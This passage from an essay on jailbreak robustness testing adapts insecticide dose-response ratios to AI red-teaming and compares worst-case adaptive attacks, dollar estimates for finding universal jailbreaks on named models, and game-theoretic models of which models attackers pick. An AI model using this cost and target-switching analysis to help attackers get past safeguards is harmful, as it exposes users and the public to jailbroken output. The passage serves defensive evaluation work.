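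Franco used a newer attacking model in the second round, so some of the rise may come from a better attacker. Researchers who study insecticide resistance have a way to separate such effects. Insects that survive a poison pass on their resistance, so over the years it takes a larger dose to kill half of them. Laboratories track this by testing wild insects alongside a reference strain that has no resistance:

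resistance ratio = LD50 of the wild insects ÷ LD50 of the reference strain

If a weak batch of insecticide raises both numbers equally, the ratio doesn't change. AI testers could keep an old model as their reference strain. Models correspond to the insects and attacks to the insecticide, so developers want resistance to increase. Suppose last year's attacker needed 200 attempts to achieve half of the goals against the old model, while this year's attacker needs 100 against the old model and 40 against the new one. Attackers have become twice as effective, and the new model is 2.5 times easier to attack than the old one. To make this comparison for Fable 5.1, Franco would have to attack Fable 5 again with the newer attacking model.

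With a reference model, testers can tell why a curve has moved, but they can't predict where it will move next. Resistance usually builds up over many generations of insects, while an update can change a model's robustness in a day. A new attack is more like a new insecticide, because nobody can work out its potency from resistance to an old one. The developer would have to retest after every update and keep old models running for comparison.

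### Three rival approaches

Worst-case analysis, one of computer security's ways of judging defences, assumes a skilled attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to 12 published defences. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly found success rates near zero. The paper states that it examines only whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break.

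This approach accounts for attackers' learning better than a dose-response curve does, because the analyst tries to find the best attack before an adversary does. But if every defence fails, a developer can't use the result to choose between one that breaks in an hour and one that lasts a year. Nasr and colleagues do accept defences that, like encryption, rely on the amount of computation needed to break them, but only if that amount exceeds what current technology can deliver. A defence that a cluster of GPUs could break in a day doesn't qualify.

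The second approach is to estimate the cost of a break, which security specialists call the work factor. Timm and colleagues calculate roughly:

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

They estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is only a lower bound of about $14,200, because none of their candidates worked. This measure resembles a benchmark dose in dollars, but it applies to a jailbreak that people can reuse, so it suits shared attacks better than a per-person cap does. If 1,000 people use the $278 jailbreak, the search cost is about 28 cents each.

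The estimate still depends on the attacker. For chemical weapons requests on Grok 4.5, an attacker who drops weak candidates early would pay $102, while one who tests every candidate in full would pay $719. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model, so a determined group might break Fable 5 for less than $14,200.

Game theory also accounts for how attackers choose their targets. Suppose a jailbreak is worth $15,000 to an attacker, and model A costs $300 to break while model B costs $14,000. The attacker chooses A. If A's developer raises the cost to $20,000, the attacker moves to B, which now faces more attacks even though it hasn't changed. If the jailbreak were worth only $5,000, the attacker would give up instead. Timm and colleagues warn of this kind of switching between models, which no test of a single model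 can reveal.

Adversarial risk analysis applies this reasoning when the defender doesn't know the attackers' motives. The defender assigns probabilities to their aims, skills and budgets, works out how each type of attacker would respond to each possible defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. Older methods leave out the attackers' responses. Jackson and colleagues observe that risk assessment for nuclear plants assumes analysts can specify most failures in advance, and that the usual cyber-risk methods were built for human threats with fairly stable characteristics. But a game-theoretic analysis needs figures for what a jailbreak is worth to different attackers, and these are mostly guesses. Dose-response tests could at least estimate the chance of success for a given amount of effort.

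### From random pressure to determined attackers

The method works best when nobody is searching for a weakness, and becomes less reliable as attackers gain skill, time and contacts.

| Source of pressure | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users who occasionally receive a harmful answer | Good | Failures are close to random, and testers can sample similar requests |
| Low-skill users who repeat requests or try old jailbreaks | Fairly good | Testers can run the same attacks, but a newly published one changes the curve |
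| A known automated attacker | Good for that attacker only | Testers can measure its learning directly on each version of the model |
| Skilled people who share their results | Poor | One person's search reduces everyone else's dose to a few attempts |
| A determined group with time and money | Very poor | It can invent attacks, switch models and wait for an update |

For the first two groups, a provider could reasonably set a limit and measure it again with each release. For determined attackers, the curve is more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If testers break a model within ten attempts, a determined group probably can too. But if the testers fail after 10,000, the group may know something the testers don't. A provider facing such attackers should rely more on worst-case testing and on limiting what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

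Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests are in one respect harsher than reality, because outsiders usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. This is some reassurance against casual attackers, but a determined group can learn about the system over time and do much of its practice on other models, where the provider can't detect it.
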